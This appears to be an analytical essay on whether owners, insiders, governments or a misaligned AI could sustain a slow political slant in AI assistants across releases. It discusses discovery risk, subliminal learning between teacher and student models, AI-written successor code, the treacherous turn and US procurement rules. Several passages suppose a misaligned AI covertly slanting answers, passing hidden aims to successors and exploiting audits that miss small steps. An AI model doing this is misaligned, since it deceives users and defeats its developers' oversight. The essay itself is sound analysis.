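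For a sudden slant to be reversed, the people who can withdraw the release must also see the slant as a fault, or depend on others who do. OpenAI did not want to keep GPT-4o's flattery once it understood the problem. An owner who has chosen a slant will give it up only if enough users can switch to a comparable assistant, or if the employees needed to maintain the slant refuse to do so.

A rollback ends one episode, but only real consequences for the actor discourage the next attempt. That requires investigators to be able to tell a deliberate change from an accident, for example from records of who wrote and approved it. A misaligned AI could lose a lot, because developers who discovered its aims could retrain or withdraw it. An employee who was about to leave anyway would lose little, as would an owner who cared more about a single election than about the assistant's future.

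## Who could keep a slow drift going over many releases?

An actor who slants an assistant two days before a vote needs to control it only until the vote. Spreading the same tilt over 20 releases takes about a year and a half at ChatGPT's recent pace of one release every four weeks. In that time employees change jobs, the company replaces its models several times, and auditors and journalists keep asking questions. The case for slow drift assumes that a patient actor can keep control through all of this.

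To keep a slow drift going over many releases, an actor needs continued access to whatever shapes the answers and must keep the same aim throughout. Unless the actor is willing to act openly, it must also limit the plan to a few people. The slant must survive when the provider retrains or replaces the model, or the actor must be able to restore it.

| Need | Owner | Insider | Government | Misaligned AI |
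|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued access | Lasts as long as ownership | Ends with the job or a change of duties | Lasts as long as the law or contract | Depends on developers letting it work on later models |
| Stable aim | Likely, unless sales suffer | Likely over a year or two | May change at the next election | Uncertain from one model to the next |
| Few people who know | Hard if staff must do the work | Possible alone | Very hard | Possible, since no human has to know |
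| Survival of the tilt | Can repeat the order for each model | Needs influence over each new model | Rules can cover every new model | Must reach its successors somehow |

An owner comes closest to meeting all four needs. Musk's aim seems to have been stable, since he was still promoting Grok as the "non-woke" alternative in early 2026, months after the changes of July 2025. But he pursued it in public, and an owner who doesn't mind publicity has little need for small steps. To keep a drift secret, an owner would need the people who train and test each model to stay silent.

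An insider may not have to tell anyone, but has the least control over the assistant. ChatGPT's default model changed in March, May, August and October 2026, and to keep a drift going they would have needed influence over each replacement.

A government can write its wishes into rules that apply to every new model, so a slant can survive retraining more easily. Officials, company lawyers and engineers all see the rules, which makes them very hard to keep secret, but some governments don't need secrecy. DeepSeek's frequent refusals on topics censored in China presumably reflect rules that everyone in the industry knows about.

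### How the risk of discovery adds up

A plan that runs for many releases gives other people many chances to find out about it. If the chance of discovery is *p* at each release, and each release is independent of the others, the chance of discovery within *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each release carries a 3 per cent chance of being caught, an actor who continues the drift over 20 releases has a 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent, chance of being caught at least once. An actor who made a single change at the same risk would face only a 3 per cent chance.

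The number of people who know about the plan matters just as much. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it at each release, through conscience, carelessness or a quarrel with the boss.

| People who know | After 5 releases | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 10 | 39% | 63% | 87% |

These sums probably overstate the risk of discovery somewhat, because some plans are better hidden than others. If half of all plans have a 6 per cent chance of discovery per release and the other half have none, the average is still 3 per cent at the start, but only about 35 per cent of the plans are discovered within 20 releases. This is because the badly hidden plans tend to be discovered early, leaving mostly plans that have no chance of discovery.

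A defender of the slow-drift argument can also reply that a small step carries less risk than a large one. Whether this helps the actor depends on how much less. Suppose that introducing the whole tilt at once carries a 46 per cent risk. If the risk shrinks in proportion to the step, each of 20 small steps carries about 3 per cent, but their combined risk is still 46 per cent, so the actor gains nothing by going slowly. If halving a step cuts its risk to a quarter, all 20 steps together carry a risk of only about 3 per cent. This second case may well describe users and auditors who compare each release with the last one, since they miss small steps almost entirely. But a colleague who knows about the plan can reveal it however small the latest step was.

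Small steps are also easier to deny, because an actor caught after one can call it a side effect of an update. That excuse becomes less believable as the steps continue in the same direction. If accidental shifts were equally likely to go left or right, ten in a row would go the same way about once in 500 times.

### What survives when a company retrains a model

A tilt that depends on a system prompt lasts until someone rewrites the prompt. For tilts that come from training, the best evidence is *Value Drifts*, which followed small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The study repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

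The models took on most of their stances early in supervised fine-tuning. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written examples, neutral answers hardly increased, and the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. The examples leaned the same way. In samples on the topics tested, 72 per cent of WildChat was neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca was supportive, although both collections are usually used to teach models to follow instructions.

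The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. With two popular datasets, it changed the models' stances much less. The paper calls the changes minimal, although one of the three methods raised support on climate change by 27 points. In most pairs, the two answers differed in style but took much the same side, so the model could learn little about politics from them. The researchers then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these, one method, DPO, could shift the models' stances considerably. Another method, PPO, which penalises departures from the earlier model, moved the stance on immigration by at most 2 points.

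A tilt is therefore likely to last if the company keeps using the training examples that produced it, and may disappear when the company replaces them. Someone with influence over only one late stage of training can't count on the next model to lean the same way. The models in the study had 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers did not look at what models learn before post-training.

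### Could an AI pass its aims to its successors?

A misaligned AI could keep a drift going if later models shared its aim. One ordinary way they could come to share it is by training on text the AI wrote. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, became more neutral, probably because they picked up habits from the visible text of GPT-3.5's answers, which are known for being cautious and neutral.

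Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger route, which they called subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything besides numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than before, although the word never appeared in the lists it was trained on. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for a few animals in an open Qwen model.

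In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model, and they had a theoretical reason to expect this. A student learns through many small adjustments to its weights. If it started from the same weights as the teacher, an adjustment that makes the numbers it generates more like the teacher's tends to pull the rest of its behaviour the same way. On this account, a trait could pass between releases that a company builds on one base model, but the transfer would stop when the company trained a new base.

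Later work makes the condition less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the number experiment on Pythia and OLMo, very small open models whose training history is public. They compared the students with control students whose teacher did not have the preference. The table shows the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and how much the preference rose for the typical student in that group.

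| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can happen without a shared base, but there is usually little of it. Tang and colleagues also tested a form of training in which the student writes text and is corrected using the teacher's probabilities for each word. Preferences passed on more consistently this way, and with less training. The researchers point out that companies increasingly use this kind of training for real models.

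Nief and colleagues doubt that the channel is stable. They found the effect when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in about half of its answers when it had the same prompt as in training, but in only 13 per cent when it had none. Tang and colleagues dispute part of this, because they got transfer when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights. The results may differ because the teams used different models and settings.

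Copies can also be inexact. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models often picked up traits related to their teacher's, either alongside the teacher's own traits or in place of them. Such errors are harmless when the trait is a favourite colour, but over several generations they could turn one aim into another.

Small losses of a tendency from one model to the next add up. At its 2026 pace, ChatGPT would get about eight new default models in the year and a half that 20 releases take. If each kept 90 per cent of its predecessor's tendency, 43 per cent of the original would be left after all eight, and if each kept half, less than 1 per cent would.

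Continuing a drift would also take more than an inherited preference, such as a fondness for cats. A successor would have to inherit the aim and a willingness to act on it over several releases, and then work out how far the earlier models had got. The experiments on favourite animals, trees and colours show that a company can't rule out inheritance just by reading the training data, but they don't show that a successor could do all this.

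### How much of the work does AI already do?

An AI could directly influence successors that don't share its aim if developers gave it enough of the work of building them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public and used the same publication to urge an industry-wide pause in AI development.

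According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic cautioned that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Engineers still direct and review the work, and the company doesn't claim that its models can build their successors unaided or inevitably will.

The share of code an AI writes is also the wrong measure of its influence on slant. A program that loads training data has no political slant, whoever wrote it. Slant depends on who chooses the fine-tuning examples, who writes the instructions for graders and who checks the results. An AI that wrote most of the fine-tuning examples but only 5 per cent of the code would have more influence over a successor's political answers than one that wrote 95 per cent of the code and none of the examples. Anthropic's figures do suggest that human reviewers have much more to read than two years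 ago, and so perhaps less time for each change.

### Why a short-lived model might not be patient

A misaligned AI that planned a slow drift would have to act through models that don't exist yet. ChatGPT's default models of 2026 each lasted two or three months before being replaced. Such quick replacement matters for the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Waiting makes sense for an AI that expects to be around later, or expects its successors to share its goals.

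If each new model has an even chance of sharing its predecessor's aim, the chance that the aim survives eight replacements is one in 256. A model with only this aim would then do better to act at once, unless acting after the eighth replacement would achieve more than 256 times as much. If the chance of inheritance were 95 per cent, the aim would survive eight replacements about two times in three, and waiting would be better if it achieved more than about 1.5 times as much.

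A misaligned model that will soon be replaced therefore has more reason to slant its answers suddenly than gradually, but a sudden slant is more likely to expose it. Such a model may have no good way to steer opinion. That could change if memory carried an aim from one model to the next, as it does for the agent in Westover and Khandelwal's fictional scenario.

### Drift that nobody plans

None of these obstacles applies to a drift that nobody plans. It can continue as long as some pressure pushes successive releases in the same direction, and nobody needs access or secrecy.

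User ratings can keep a slow drift going. Thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, in an update whose parts had each looked good alone, and they could favour a political side in the same way. For each release, a company might make two candidates and keep the one that test users rate higher. Suppose the candidates' slants vary at random around that of the current version, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1. If users always preferred the candidate further to the right, the assistant would move right by about 0.017 per release and 0.34 over 20 releases, without anyone intending it.

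Users don't choose on politics alone. To produce a drift of 0.20 in this example, slant would have to determine about six in ten of their choices, which seems like a lot for a product that people mostly use for things other than politics. The pressure would be stronger if the company rated answers to political questions separately.

Commercial incentives can either limit a drift or sustain it. People in the Stanford study trusted neutral answers more, so a company that wants the widest audience has a reason to move a left-leaning assistant toward the centre and then stop. A company whose customers mostly share one outlook has a reason to keep going. Companies also have an interest in how their assistants describe certain subjects, such as proposals to regulate AI. Most published bias tests measure left or right lean and could easily miss a slant on those subjects.

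### From an executive order to a contract clause

Political pressure is easier to document because governments put it in writing. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

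The order applies only to what the government buys, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But its idea of neutrality is one-sided, since it calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and all of its examples of bias are of models that leaned left.

The rules became milder as officials turned them into contract terms. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) instructed agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. His version of the neutrality principle leaves out the order's words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers, and they may ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The memo expires after two years unless Vought's office extends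 it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, softened the rules further. After two rounds of public comment, it dropped most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" from its contract clause, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. From 19 October 2026, contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time.

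The Defense Department was stricter. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the department makes compliance mandatory and gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer.

A purchasing rule could change the answers that ordinary users get, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to build a separate version for the government. Kristian Stout, an expert quoted in FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan*, said that federal purchasing can put "significant downstream pressure" on product design, especially at smaller firms. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the softer GSA clause, but warned in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that an administration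 could still interpret it broadly to push a political agenda with vendors.

So far, there is better evidence of political pressure than of any effect on assistants. Brookings found no meaningful move to the right in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama in 2025, and the small shift that *Changing Tunes* found has several other possible causes. The pressure may also reverse before it moves an assistant very far, since a new president can replace an executive order.

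The same rules could help expose a drift, because they give a large customer the right to see prompts and test results. However, the GSA clause requires contractors to report a change within seven days only if it is "material" and "materially increases" bias. A drift in steps too small to count as material would never trigger a report. Like any release-to-release comparison, the clause can therefore miss the total change, unless the government's own tests use a frozen baseline.

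### Can a whole society drift without a plan?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for unplanned drift. It argues that people could lose control of their societies through incremental progress in AI, even if no AI system seeks power.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. A state funded by income tax needs citizens who earn, so it has a reason to keep them educated and fairly content. That reason weakens if AI does the work and the state is funded by taxes on AI companies. Competition also pushes firms and officials to hand control to AI, because those who keep humans in charge lose ground to those who don't.

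Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that each system weakens the others' defences. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use their money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that help them earn more. A slanted assistant could become part of this loop if it made people more comfortable with the changes that benefited its maker.

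This explains how a drift can have a direction without anyone planning it. But the argument is about who holds influence in society, and it doesn't predict whether an assistant's answers on rent or immigration will move left or right. It also covers a far longer period than 20 releases.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the process worse but none that slows it down. The society they describe slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, he says, whereas people in real societies organise, fight over new technologies and sometimes reverse course. He expects open conflict over AI well before any quiet loss of control is complete.

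The history of the GSA clause supports Jedlička on a small scale, because critics objected to the draft and the agency removed much of what they disliked. But those critics had a published text to object to, and people can't organise against a drift of 0.01 per release that no one has measured. His objection is therefore stronger when applied to the loss of jobs or votes, which people feel, than to a slow change in an assistant's answers. It would also apply to slant if auditors regularly published results that people could argue over.

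### Is unplanned drift likelier than a plot?

Unplanned drift is probably more likely than a plot, because a plot has to meet all four needs at once. If an actor had an independent 70 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all four only 24 per cent of the time. Someone must also want to try. Unplanned drift needs only a steady incentive, and ratings, customers and governments all provide incentives of some kind. The small shifts that auditors have measured fit this view but only weakly support it, because a well-run plot would produce similar shifts.

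An unplanned drift is more likely than a deliberate one, but it isn't necessarily more harmful. Incentives conflict and change, so an unplanned drift may stop at the centre or reverse, and a provider that discovers one usually has little reason to defend it. Someone who planned a drift would keep it going in one direction and concentrate it on the topics they cared about.

There is also a case between the two, in which an owner sees an accidental drift toward his own views and leaves it alone. He needs no special access and only has to decide that correcting the drift is not a priority. The few employees who know about the scores can truthfully say that nobody slanted the assistant.
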